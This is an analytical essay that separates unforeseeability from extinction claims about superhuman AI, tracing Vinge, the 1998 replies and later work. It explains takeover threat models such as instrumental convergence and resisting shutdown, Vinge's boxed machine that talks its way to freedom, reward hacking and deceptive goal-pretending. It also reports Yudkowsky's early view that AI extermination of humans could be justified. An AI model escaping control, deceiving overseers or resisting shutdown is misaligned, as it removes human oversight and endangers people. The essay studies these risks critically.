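# Unforeseeable Consequences and Human Extinction as Two Separate Claims about Superhuman AI

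## The two claims and how they differ

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is artificial intelligence that would far exceed the best human performance in nearly every kind of thinking. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces worry about such machines to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day rule the world, and to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that intelligent machines would eventually take control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a smarter successor, which could build a smarter one still. He called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion".

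Writers often treat two pessimistic claims about superhuman AI as one. The first is that nobody can know in advance what its arrival will bring, and the second is that its arrival threatens to end the human species. The first concerns what people can know and the second what will happen, and a person can accept either while rejecting the other.

Neither claim has a settled name. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "extinction doctrine". *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) presents much of the same reasoning as the "Problem of Power-Seeking". The claim about knowledge usually has no name of its own and is discussed under the term "singularity", which *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) explains as the turn after which AI development is "out of human control and hard to predict".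 "Unforeseeability claim" and "extinction claim" are this report's labels, not terms from the literature.

### Superhuman AI, existential risk and extinction

Writers define "superhuman" differently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. For the AI researcher Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a system somewhat more capable than the most capable human is enough. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses the term "extremely powerful" AI for AI with whatever capabilities it would take to threaten human survival. This definition doesn't mention intelligence, so millions of AIs at roughly human level might qualify if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons.

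That last case shows that the two claims are separate. People usually call superhuman AI unpredictable because it would be smarter than those trying to predict it. That reason doesn't apply to a large population of AIs no smarter than a person, but such a population could be just as lethal.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Vold and Harris report wide agreement that extinction counts, but found only one author who restricts the term to extinction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish four disasters: everyone dies; the population shrinks drastically for thousands of years; people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices; or AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. They use "doom" for only the first three. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that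 their "extinction doctrine" includes some futures in which humans survive, such as permanent subjugation. The extinction claim itself is narrower than these concepts and covers only the death of every human.

### The versions of each claim

The unforeseeability claim is that nobody can predict the effects of superhuman AI before it exists. Its best-known statement is a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. The claim has a weaker and a stronger version, and switching between them causes much confusion.

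The strong version of the claim about unforeseeable consequences is that nobody can know anything useful about them in advance. Vold and Harris cite Cortese, who holds that superintelligent systems would be "inextricably unpredictable", so we can't say anything even about their goals. The weak version is that nobody can predict a superhuman AI's particular actions or the course of events, though some outcomes may still be predictable.

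The extinction claim can be made with different degrees of confidence. The weakest version is that superhuman AI could kill everyone. Vold and Harris reconstruct an argument for this version, hedged at nearly every step. It is possible to build an AI with a decisive advantage over every other form of intelligence, and people may not be able to control it. Its intelligence does not determine its goals, so those goals could conflict with human values. AI systems are also likely to adopt certain intermediate aims that are bad for humans. Therefore, it is possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat. The argument does not yield a probability, and Vold and Harris say that assigning one is not their goal.

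Other people think extinction is likely, and some think it is nearly certain. A person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe is half-jokingly called their p(doom). Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list that runs from 0% for Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, through 10 to 25% for Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and 50% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, to above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field.

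These figures are not all estimates of the same outcome. Amodei's was for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, including through misuse by people and states. The list also puts Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, at 50%, based on his remark that he was "kind of 50-50" about whether humanity would find a good way forward. A footnote in the same paper puts him at 10 to 20% for extinction within three decades. The figures show that people hold all the versions, but they don't show much else.

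Bales and colleagues describe a similar range of views. A small, vocal group considers extinction the default result of advanced AI, others think catastrophe is unlikely but worth taking seriously, and still others doubt it is even that likely. They advise reading the arguments as aiming to establish plausibility, not proof or very high probability.

### Four things to predict

"Unforeseeable" leaves open what nobody can foresee. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help it pay for research assistants and for computers to search through possible proofs.

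Predicting one of a superhuman AI's actions, such as which computers it rents on a given morning, looks hopeless. Predicting its path, meaning the whole sequence of steps by which it gets money and machines, is hardly easier, since there are a great many ways to do it. But if the system is competent and nobody stops it, it is fairly safe to predict that it will end up with more computing power than it started with, because so many of the paths lead there. Whether that outcome is good for anybody else is a separate question.

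In other sciences, an outcome can be predictable even when the path to it is not. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, yet the laws of thermodynamics predict the properties of the whole gas very reliably. Likewise, he argues, nobody can say which company or technical standard will win, but the overall power of information technology follows a smooth exponential curve. The analogy shows that unpredictable paths can lead to predictable outcomes, but not that this is true of superhuman AI. A gas is predictable because the variations among countless molecules average out, and no such averaging occurs with one very capable agent pursuing one plan.

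The difference between predicting an outcome and judging whether it is good is easy to miss, but Kurzweil's forecast illustrates it. He expects humans to merge with their machines and welcomes the prospect. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the same future, with human minds uploaded to computers, and class it, with some doubt, as survival. They quote the jurist Richard Posner's observation that people regard early hominids as extinct, not as having turned into us. Two forecasters could agree on every physical detail of this future and still disagree about whether humanity had survived. The death of every human leaves much less room for such disagreement, so people almost always treat the extinction claim as a judgement that the outcome is terrible, even though it is strictly a prediction.

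### The standard argument for extinction

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the case that AI will destroy humanity to two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Much of the literature is about the second premise, and the usual reasoning is that such systems will have different goals from ours and that this will lead to conflict.

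An AI could end up with goals that differ from ours if alignment fails. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour fit what its makers or humanity want, and Bales and colleagues describe two ways in which it already goes wrong on a small scale. Both arise in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a reward signal, and is adjusted to score better next time. First, the designers may reward the wrong thing. One team rewarded a system with points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Second, even if the reward is right, the system may learn a goal that fits only the training conditions. Another team trained a system to gather apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, and kept picking them up in places where there were no monsters.

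According to the orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence would not by itself correct such errors, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom argues for this by treating intelligence as skill at finding means to ends, which implies nothing about what the ends are. Bales and colleagues report that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon disagree, arguing that a system dangerous enough to threaten humanity would need a richer intelligence, able to reflect on its own goals and revise them. But historically, many intelligent people have threatened large parts of humanity without any such reflection stopping them.

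Instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, connects wrong goals to conflict with people. An agent with nearly any goal is more likely to achieve it if it survives, keeps that goal and has more resources. People need those resources too and may try to switch the system off, so a superhuman AI would have reasons to get them out of the way even if it bore them no ill will.

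The two theses have opposite implications for foreseeability. The orthogonality thesis implies that a system's high intelligence does not reveal its goals, and the range of possible goals is enormous. The instrumental convergence thesis implies that forecasters can still predict something about its behaviour, and the extinction argument depends on this limited predictability. In a post for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, John Danaher noted that the instrumental convergence thesis makes superintelligent AI "slightly more predictable from a human standpoint".

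The thesis that most possible goals lead to common aims faces two objections. First, some of these aims may not be common. Bales and colleagues cite the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argues that an AI unable to control its improved successor might well refuse to improve itself. They also report an objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which seems to me more damaging. The goals that matter are the ones future systems will actually have, which will depend on human intentions, training data and technical limits, and a thesis about most possible goals may not apply to them.

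 It would leave both theses true and the argument without a conclusion about any system that anyone is going to build.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne come at the matter from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They find four main ways. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research; in either case the first premise fails. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might give it no reason to destroy people, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that has such a reason. Humanity dies out only if all four fail. Writing a, b, c and d for the chance that each one works, given that those before it have failed, they get

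P(doom) = (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d)

If each of the four has a 90% chance of working, the probability of doom is 1 in 10,000. At 50% each it is about 6%, and at 10% each about 66%. Moderate disagreements about the individual chances therefore lead to huge disagreements about the probability of doom. The method also shifts some of the burden of proof to anyone confident of survival, who has to say which of the four will work, and those stories are speculative too.

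### Four combinations

Each pairing of the two claims has someone who holds it.

| | Holds the extinction claim | Does not hold it |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds the unforeseeability claim** | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (weak unforeseeability, near-certain extinction) | Tyler Cowen (close to strong unforeseeability) |
| **Does not hold it** | Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (a significant probability of doom) | Yann LeCun |

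*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that superhuman AI would almost certainly cause human extinction, though how it would do so is uncertain. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2023 that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, and treated extinction as one distant possibility among many.

The lower row needs some explanation. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne leave the question of exactly how AI would destroy humanity outside their analysis, but they don't call it unanswerable, and they think people know quite a lot about the goals AI systems will form. Their "doom" also covers more than extinction, though they invite readers to substitute a stricter notion. LeCun, as Amadori and colleagues quote him, makes an optimistic forecast that very smart systems will help science and business and break down language barriers, changing work much as earlier technological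 revolutions did.

Two simple cases prove that the claims are independent. A table of who holds each claim cannot prove this, because people can hold inconsistent views. Vold and Harris offer an asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs as perhaps the clearest example of an existential risk, and astronomers could compute such an asteroid's path well in advance, so extinction does not imply unforeseeability. Unforeseeability does not imply extinction either. Kurzweil mentions the contest between rival wireless standards, whose winner nobody could reliably predict, though nobody's survival depended on it.

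### When the claims conflict

Some versions of the two claims contradict each other. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 95% claims to know something very useful about superhuman AI. If nobody can know anything useful about it in advance, nobody can justify that estimate or LeCun's estimate of 0%. Nobody could rule out extinction, but nobody could rule out any other logically consistent future either.

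So in practice people use strong unforeseeability to argue against the extinction claim, even though it sounds like the more frightening doctrine. Müller writes that discussions of superintelligence run into an old problem in the theory of knowledge, "Can we know the ways of the omniscient?", and that opponents conclude ethics should attend to the smaller problems of actual AI. Vold and Harris answer Cortese's version of this argument with instrumental convergence, the idea that one can infer some of a system's intermediate aims without knowing its final goal. Anyone who argues for a confident extinction claim needs some reply of this kind.

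Weak unforeseeability causes no such trouble, and a line of probability theory shows why. The chance of extinction is a sum over all the paths events might take:

P(extinction) = Σ P(path) × P(extinction | path)

Suppose there are a hundred possible paths, each with a 1% chance of being the real one. Nobody could confidently predict which one will happen, whether 95 of them end in extinction or only five do. But the probability of extinction is 95% in the first case and 5% in the second.

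Amadori and colleagues observe this combination among the people they survey. Their paper sorts expert opinion into three camps. In the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. In the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of the AI. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning the existing order. According to the paper, proponents of the extinction doctrine consider it impossible to predict precisely what will happen once a superintelligence has escaped control, yet they tend to forecast an outcome incompatible with human life. The paper provides quotations for the forecast but none for the admission of ignorance. The position as described is still coherent, because someone can be confident of an outcome without knowing the path to it.

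The weak version can even support the extinction claim. An obvious objection to the standard argument is that people design AI systems and would not release a lethal one. Bales and colleagues answer that misaligned behaviour may be hard to foresee before release, so well-meaning developers and regulators could be unable to prevent a catastrophe. Unpredictability removes a safeguard in this case, but the danger itself still has to come from the system's power and goals.

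### From ignorance to a bad outcome

The claim that the effects of superhuman AI are unforeseeable reflects pessimism about what humans can know. Taken alone, it gives no more reason to expect disaster than paradise. Kurzweil grants that people will find it hard to see past the singularity. In a separate essay, *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, he repeats this but says that people can still make meaningful statements about the world beyond it. His own predictions are mostly hopeful, including long lives and an end to poverty, though he concedes that the same technologies bring serious dangers.

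Not knowing what superhuman AI will do implies that the outcome will probably be terrible only if most of the possible outcomes are terrible. Grace sets out the version of this argument common among people who work on AI risk: superhuman systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be about as bad by human standards as an empty universe, and enough systems with such goals would be able to take control of the future from humans. The second of these claims supplies the reason for pessimism. If people cannot control which goals a system ends up with, and nearly all the goals it might end up with are deadly, then not knowing the goal is itself a reason to expect a terrible outcome.

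Grace doubts that step. Human values differ from person to person, and an AI whose goals fell within that range need be no worse than a future in the hands of other people. Training also need not miss by much. Grace compares omitting a single component of human value, such as boredom, which a familiar argument says would ruin the future, to leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. She allows for one way this could fail badly, which is that a system understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to act on different ones. Otherwise, an imperfect fit does not establish doom, because the fit only has to be close enough, and nobody knows how close that is.

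## Vinge's 1993 essay and the replies of 1998

Vernor Vinge made both claims in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a short paper he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium that March. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes to it: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", links between people and computers so close that the people count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the human brain.

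Vinge expected a break with the past because of the speed at which machines could solve problems. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection, in which every variation has to be tried out in the real world. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that machines running such trials even faster would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals, and that they could use their speed to build still more intelligent successors. He called this the Singularity, the point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

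### The opaque wall

Vinge suspected that science-fiction writers were the first to feel the effect. A writer can put a faster-than-light ship in a story without knowing how to build one, but a character much cleverer than the writer is harder to create, because the writer has to think of the clever things the character does. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to write specific stories about what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once put the unknowable millions of years ahead. By 1993, Vinge wrote, even interplanetary empires seemed to belong to the post-human era.

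The writers' difficulty is better evidence for weak unforeseeability than for strong. A novelist needs particulars, such as what the superhuman character says at dinner and how it gets the money. Someone who can't supply those may still be able to predict who wins. The general argument behind the difficulty, that predicting a mind requires a mind at least as capable, is also mainly about particulars.

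Vinge himself predicted outcomes without specifying how they would happen. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines, physically or with built-in rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. To argue against physical confinement, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. He doesn't say what the advice would be, and his prediction doesn't depend on it. He expected built-in rules to fail because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals.

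The prisoner in this example only thinks fast, which Vinge calls "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, and he doubts that anyone can say precisely what it would be like. A dog's mind running at very high speed might go through a thousand years of dog life without reaching one human insight. Yet he thinks the best guesses about the world after the Singularity will come from thinking about strong superhumanity, so he does not regard guessing as useless.

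### How Vinge could rank the outcomes

Vinge writes that the post-human era could be "pretty bad". The physical extinction of the human race is one possibility, he writes, and perhaps not the scariest. He then turns to the ways people treat animals. Superhuman beings might still want minds of roughly human ability for humble jobs inside their machines. Some of these minds might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very human-like, but so devoted to their task that they would be in a mental hospital today, and they might be the closest thing to humans left.

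Vinge claims both that the future is unknowable and that it might hold something worse than extinction. These claims are compatible partly because he compares outcomes without saying how likely they are. Anyone can judge whether it would be worse to die or to end up as a component, just as anyone can prefer one raffle prize to another before the draw. His extinction claim is therefore the weakest version, that extinction could happen.

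Vinge's reason for listing these outcomes is an analogy. About what happens a month or a day after the Singularity he writes, "I have only analogies to point to", and he names the rise of humankind. A reader can infer from it that once one kind of creature becomes far more capable than the others, their fate depends largely on what it wants and on the side effects of what it does. Humans have exterminated some species, breed others for food, keep dogs as pets and have never noticed most kinds of beetle, so the analogy does not supply probabilities. An analogy is also a kind of model, and Vinge had written that the models must be discarded. His essay is consistent only if he meant the models people use for detailed forecasts.

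Vinge thought nobody could prevent the Singularity, since any country that banned the research would only let someone else get there first. But people would be the ones to start it, and he thought they were free to set initial conditions that made the result less hostile to them: "Even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things." He conceded that the right nudge may not be clear. Someone who sets off an avalanche can't predict where each rock will land, but may know which side of the ridge it will go down. Choosing the initial conditions with care would be pointless without at least that much knowledge.

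Vinge made little progress in finding a good way to influence the outcome. He had hoped that intelligence amplification, the use of technology to strengthen human minds, would be safer than building AI because humans would take part in what followed. In the end, he was sure only that his proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. An early reader had pointed out that amplified individuals would make a rather sinister elite. Millions of years of evolution also make humans treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an improved human one.

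At the end of the essay, Vinge supposes that everything goes well, and humans become their own successors and live as long as the universe lasts. Even so, minds that can copy and merge pieces of themselves would make the new era "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". It matches people's happiest dreams in some ways, but in others it looks a lot like his worst case. This difficulty differs from the opaque wall, because Vinge can describe this future in some detail but can't say whether it is good. If good and evil don't apply after the Singularity, then "pretty bad" in his earlier ranking is a judgment by present-day standards only.

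### The black hole that is not in the essay

Many people know Vinge's idea through a comparison with black holes, but his 1993 essay does not mention black holes, event horizons or goldfish. Its image from physics is the shock wave in a compressible flow, and its animals include rabbits, robins, chimpanzees, whales and the dog. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* repeats an account in which the essay compares the change to the singularity at the edge of a black hole and describes post-humans as being as unknowable to us as our civilisation is to a goldfish. The Long Now Foundation credits Vinge with applying the metaphor of the event horizon, the boundary at which light disappears into a black hole, to human events.

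The black hole comparison comes from Vinge's earlier column in *Omni* magazine, published in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". According to the Wikipedia article *Technological singularity*, he likened the transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

The horizon of a black hole and its centre are different metaphors for what can't be foreseen. The horizon suits strong unforeseeability because it hides what lies behind it from everyone outside, however good their theories are, even though known physics describes a fall through it well. The centre allows for partial knowledge, since the current theory breaks down there but a better one might succeed. When Vinge explained in 1998 why he had liked the word "singularity", he cited its use in general relativity for the point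 at which a simple model breaks down and a more complicated one has to take over.

### Fast and slow takeoffs

In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) put the claim in comparative terms, saying that what lies beyond the Singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". He still saw the rise of humankind as perhaps the closest analogy. He called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future in sight, but noted that it could also be catastrophic and asked how people could make the bad versions less likely.

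His answer was mostly about speed. In a soft takeoff the transition takes years, and he saw many reasons to be hopeful about that. In a hard takeoff it might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, more like an earthquake than a social change. He imagined one starting as the side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup, or as the climax of an arms race. Unpredictability makes a hard takeoff worse, since nobody can prepare for a disaster that gives no notice. But this unpredictability is about when the takeoff will begin, which people could get wrong even if they knew exactly what a superhuman mind would do.

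Vinge again recommended intelligence amplification to make a soft takeoff more likely. This time he said the research should be public and benefit as many people as possible, so that people might keep up with events as the runaway approached. His recommendation depends on a forecast that slower transitions tend to end better.

### The replies that Hanson collected

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get people to argue about Vinge's concept of the singularity instead of their own versions. Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did, after which Vinge responded and a two-week discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later republished eight of the comments in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity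 concept*.

Vinge was used to audiences who doubted that machines could ever match a human mind. These commentators mostly accepted that machines could, and instead attacked his claim that the consequences would be unknowable. In his response, Vinge reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence could plausibly result from a few more years of progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The novelist David Brin had listed a singularity and self-destruction as separate futures. Vinge replied that, unfortunately, his version of the singularity "does not preclude side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". He thus treated extinction as a possibility that unforeseeability left open, but did not use unforeseeability to argue that extinction would happen.

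### Bostrom's three claims

Nick Bostrom complained in his comment that people used "the singularity" for at least three separate ideas. Verticality is the claim that technological progress will become so fast that its curve looks almost vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that people will create minds more intelligent than human ones. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can know what the world will be like afterwards, which is stronger than saying that nobody knows yet. Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third didn't, people would say that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had misdescribed it.

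Bostrom doubted Unpredictability even if the other two held. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and if several independent ones competed, he expected some of their behaviour to be predictable from economics. The physicist Michael Nielsen similarly commented that predicting something only means giving some possible futures a higher probability than others. For example, superhuman AI would still be unable to signal faster than light or copy an unknown quantum state. Such examples count against the claim that nothing can be known, but Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions, and the question of human survival belongs in that category.

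Bostrom also had a practical objection. If people really believed in Unpredictability, they would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they couldn't anticipate what their present actions would do to the world after it. A little decision theory makes the point precisely. Take two actions, a and b, and compare the expected value, EV, of the later world under each:

EV(a) − EV(b) = Σ [P(outcome | a) − P(outcome | b)] × V(outcome)

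Here V is how good or bad each outcome would be. Someone who knows nothing about how present actions affect later outcomes has no reason to give an outcome different probabilities under a and b. Every bracket is then zero, and so is the total, however good or bad the outcomes may be.

The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that Unpredictability is false. Perhaps people have no reason to steer, even if that is unwelcome. The objection works against someone who accepts Unpredictability and still wants to steer, as Vinge did if his talk of discarded models and his avalanche are both taken literally. People would also still have a reason to delay the singularity, because anyone who values the ordinary years before it would rather have more of them, even if nothing can be predicted about what follows.

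A little knowledge is enough to escape the objection. If one way of building a superintelligence gives humanity a 51% chance of surviving and another gives it 50%, the quantity in brackets is no longer zero, and with so much at stake that one-point difference could matter more than most things people worry about. Weak unforeseeability allows that much knowledge. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a later defence of treating the matter as urgent, makes a weaker reply, that we can be uncertain about what will happen and still expect the changes to be profound. That is true, but people can expect profound change without knowing which actions would improve the outcome.

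Vinge seems to have partly agreed with Bostrom. He told the commentators that scenarios can show people which symptoms to watch for and which strategies are safest, and that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death" to speculate about what superhumans might be like. During the email discussion he ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff first, and second a future with no Singularity because people never learn to manage complex software.

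### The track hypothesis

Bostrom then suggested how people might predict the later world in some detail. Humans will create the superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. Its advanced technology will then let it make the world fit those values. For each value, such as pleasure, some arrangement of matter contains as much of it as possible, and the world will tend towards that arrangement. Bostrom called these end states attractors. Only a few values are likely to appeal to the most influential people at the time, so there would be only a few attractors to consider. He called this the track hypothesis because the future would be like a set of railway tracks, each running to its own terminus.

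He acknowledged that a person who knew the track could still be ignorant of a great deal. It might be hard to compute what a universe with the greatest possible amount of pleasure would look like, and impossible to imagine how living in it would feel. He allowed that posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us in that last sense as we are to goldfish, but held that people could still predict many aspects of their behaviour.

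If the hypothesis is right, people can predict the outcome without predicting the path to it. But it depends on several assumptions that could fail. One set of values has to win, but rivals with different values might fight or compromise and reach an outcome none of them wanted. The values also have to stay fixed, as Bostrom thought they would, and the makers have to succeed in installing the values they intend. In an email that December, Bostrom (1998) wrote that a superintelligence would be able to work out people's moral system and how they meant it to apply. However, a system can understand what people want without wanting it too.

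The last assumption now looks the weakest. Bostrom thought a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible was implausible only because nobody would choose to build one. He granted that a superintelligence could acquire unintended values, but only through a serious mistake. Since then, small systems such as the boat-racing one have learned goals that nobody chose. If that can happen to a superintelligence, the list of tracks is no longer short. Many of the extra tracks would be fatal, since a machine with the goal of turning all matter into benches would also use the matter in people. The track hypothesis therefore can't be used to predict a good or bad outcome unless someone specifies which values the machine will have.

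### Goldfish and fog

Hanson's own comment disputed the idea that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. The comparison assumes that creatures can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and that none can understand another much higher up. Hanson thought this ignored a difference in kind. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. Humans have general language, and theories of language and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of ideas, and much more restricted ones. Even a very stupid computer can understand almost anything if it is explained in enough detail. Groups also understand things that no individual member does. Hanson saw no sharp horizon ahead and wrote that "our vision just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

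This answers the claim that people could understand nothing about a superhuman mind. It doesn't show that they could predict its next move, since understanding the general nature of a mind is much easier than foreseeing its decisions. In the email discussion, the programmer Hal Finney suggested that people might predict some things about posthumans without coming close to understanding them. Insects understand nothing, but their behaviour embodies a crude model of the world that works, within limits, even on people. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans with nets. But such predictions may be of little use, because a butterfly can't foresee that somebody is about to build on the meadow.

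Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On that view, a superhuman creature might have a conscious part not much deeper than a person's, supported by extraordinarily good intuition. People could more or less imagine the mind making its decisions, even though that mind would work with material no person could handle.

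Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and turned to timing. He wrote that most people would grant that a billion more years of progress might produce a world nobody can picture, but Vinge thought it could happen within a few years. Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Both objections are about Verticality, so even if they are correct, Vinge could still be right that superhuman minds are hard to predict. When Vinge replied that his two points left the form of the post-human world entirely open, Hanson gave up and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge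 seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

### Three singularities, and one range of ideas

In his comment, the Australian writer Damien Broderick reported that the transhumanist Anders Sandberg had distinguished three meanings of "singularity". In the Transcension, humans change into something completely different and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is the moment when progress, after accelerating, starts to slow down. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which people can't predict or understand much of what is going on. Vinge replied that the Wall was part of what he had wanted to convey.

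A Wall is a limit on what observers can foresee, and Broderick remarked that it resembles the Transcension only because of our ignorance. What lies behind it could be quite ordinary in its own terms. Sandberg thought the Transcension the most dangerous of the three ideas, because discussions of it so often stopped at the statement that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards. He compared this to believers ending an inquiry with "It is the Will of God", and he thought it made people feel helpless. His point is a psychological version of Bostrom's objection, that people who think they can foresee nothing stop trying to influence anything.

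Damien Sullivan, another contributor, argued that all undamaged humans and other thinking beings can comprehend the same range of ideas. Humans can act as universal computers, machines that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A superhuman mind would then differ from a human one only in degree, as a large computer differs from a small one. It might find our most advanced theorems obvious, but a broad-minded person with enough time and data could follow its reasoning. Sullivan conceded that he might never find out if he was wrong.

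In *Singularity Analysis*, a long follow-up to the exchange, Yudkowsky (1998) called this "flat wrong". He argued that some processes need a machine with at least 10^18 internal states, and he put the human brain at about 10^14 synapses, the connections between its cells. A person could work through such a process with pencil and paper over a billion lifetimes without ever holding the whole process in mind. In the same way, a dog might learn to push the right tokens around. Even a short program, he argued, could be too densely organised for a person to grasp.

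Sullivan could reply that a person with a bigger notebook and more patience would manage, and neither of them proved their case about what people can understand in principle. Who was right hardly matters for the unforeseeability claim, because people can fully understand an idea afterwards even if they had no hope of predicting it. A forecast has to come before the event, when the data that Sullivan's patient reader needs don't exist yet. The reader also needs time, which faster minds wouldn't allow, and Sullivan himself accepted that beings who thought a thousand times faster might arise and overwhelm everyone.

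Yudkowsky described a second barrier, which he called simplicity. People imagine the future by altering the present, but much of what they take for granted exists only because of accidents of history. A superintelligence could rebuild from nothing and keep none of it. Yet he also wrote that he might bet on its visible behaviour following a few simple rules, because the basic questions about humanity's fate seemed to have yes-or-no answers. Whether people live or die could have a simple answer even if the superintelligence's workings were far beyond anyone's understanding.

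### Yudkowsky's good singularity

Yudkowsky's original comment, limited to 1,500 words, is the most extreme text in the exchange. He answered "Mu", a Zen word that rejects the question, when asked what life would be like after the Singularity. He wrote that human bodies, society and even familiar physics would disappear. He answered "Yes" when asked whether the Singularity was a good thing.

He said he didn't know whether singularities upgrade the species that produce them or take them apart for spare atoms, and he warned readers that if it came down to a choice, he was on the side of the Singularity. He argued that moral questions have true answers, and that although nobody yet knows the ultimate good, superintelligent beings would be better at working it out, more likely to be influenced by it and better equipped to bring it about. One could therefore approve of what they would do without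 knowing what they would do. If they exterminated people, they would have reasons so compelling that the victims, given the same intelligence, would agree.

In *Singularity Analysis* Yudkowsky reduced humanity's prospects to three questions: whether superintelligences would still need atoms or power, whether they would consider humans valuable, and, if so, whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed the atoms and didn't value humans, he wrote, "we're dead". Other answers led to godhood, a comfortable simulated world, or being left alone. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of every question, but they changed from month to month, and he concluded that he didn't have "the vaguest idea". So he cheerfully held both the weakest extinction claim and something near strong unforeseeability.

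Yudkowsky's argument depends on the premise that intelligence leads to the right goals. He thought goals that people imposed on a machine would wear away as it rewrote itself, while rational ones would survive, and he gave an 85% chance that this became certain beyond some level of intelligence. Bostrom disagreed in his comment, calling it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent being will revolt and take up some worthy cause, since that would be at most a law of human psychology. This disagreement also explains why the two differed about prediction. Anyone who knows a machine's initial goals can predict roughly what will happen if it keeps them, but nobody can if it drops them for a moral truth that no human has found.

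Yudkowsky acknowledged that morality might be arbitrary, in which case, he wrote, "I could be suicidally wrong". Vinge responded to the comment with "great emotional resonance" and took that as a reason to be careful. He noted that many successful ideologies have told people that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not it was true. Yudkowsky later abandoned the premise that superhuman minds would find the right goals and follow them. He still thought their actions were unpredictable, and he came to expect that such minds would kill everyone.

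## Predicting a chess program's win but not its moves

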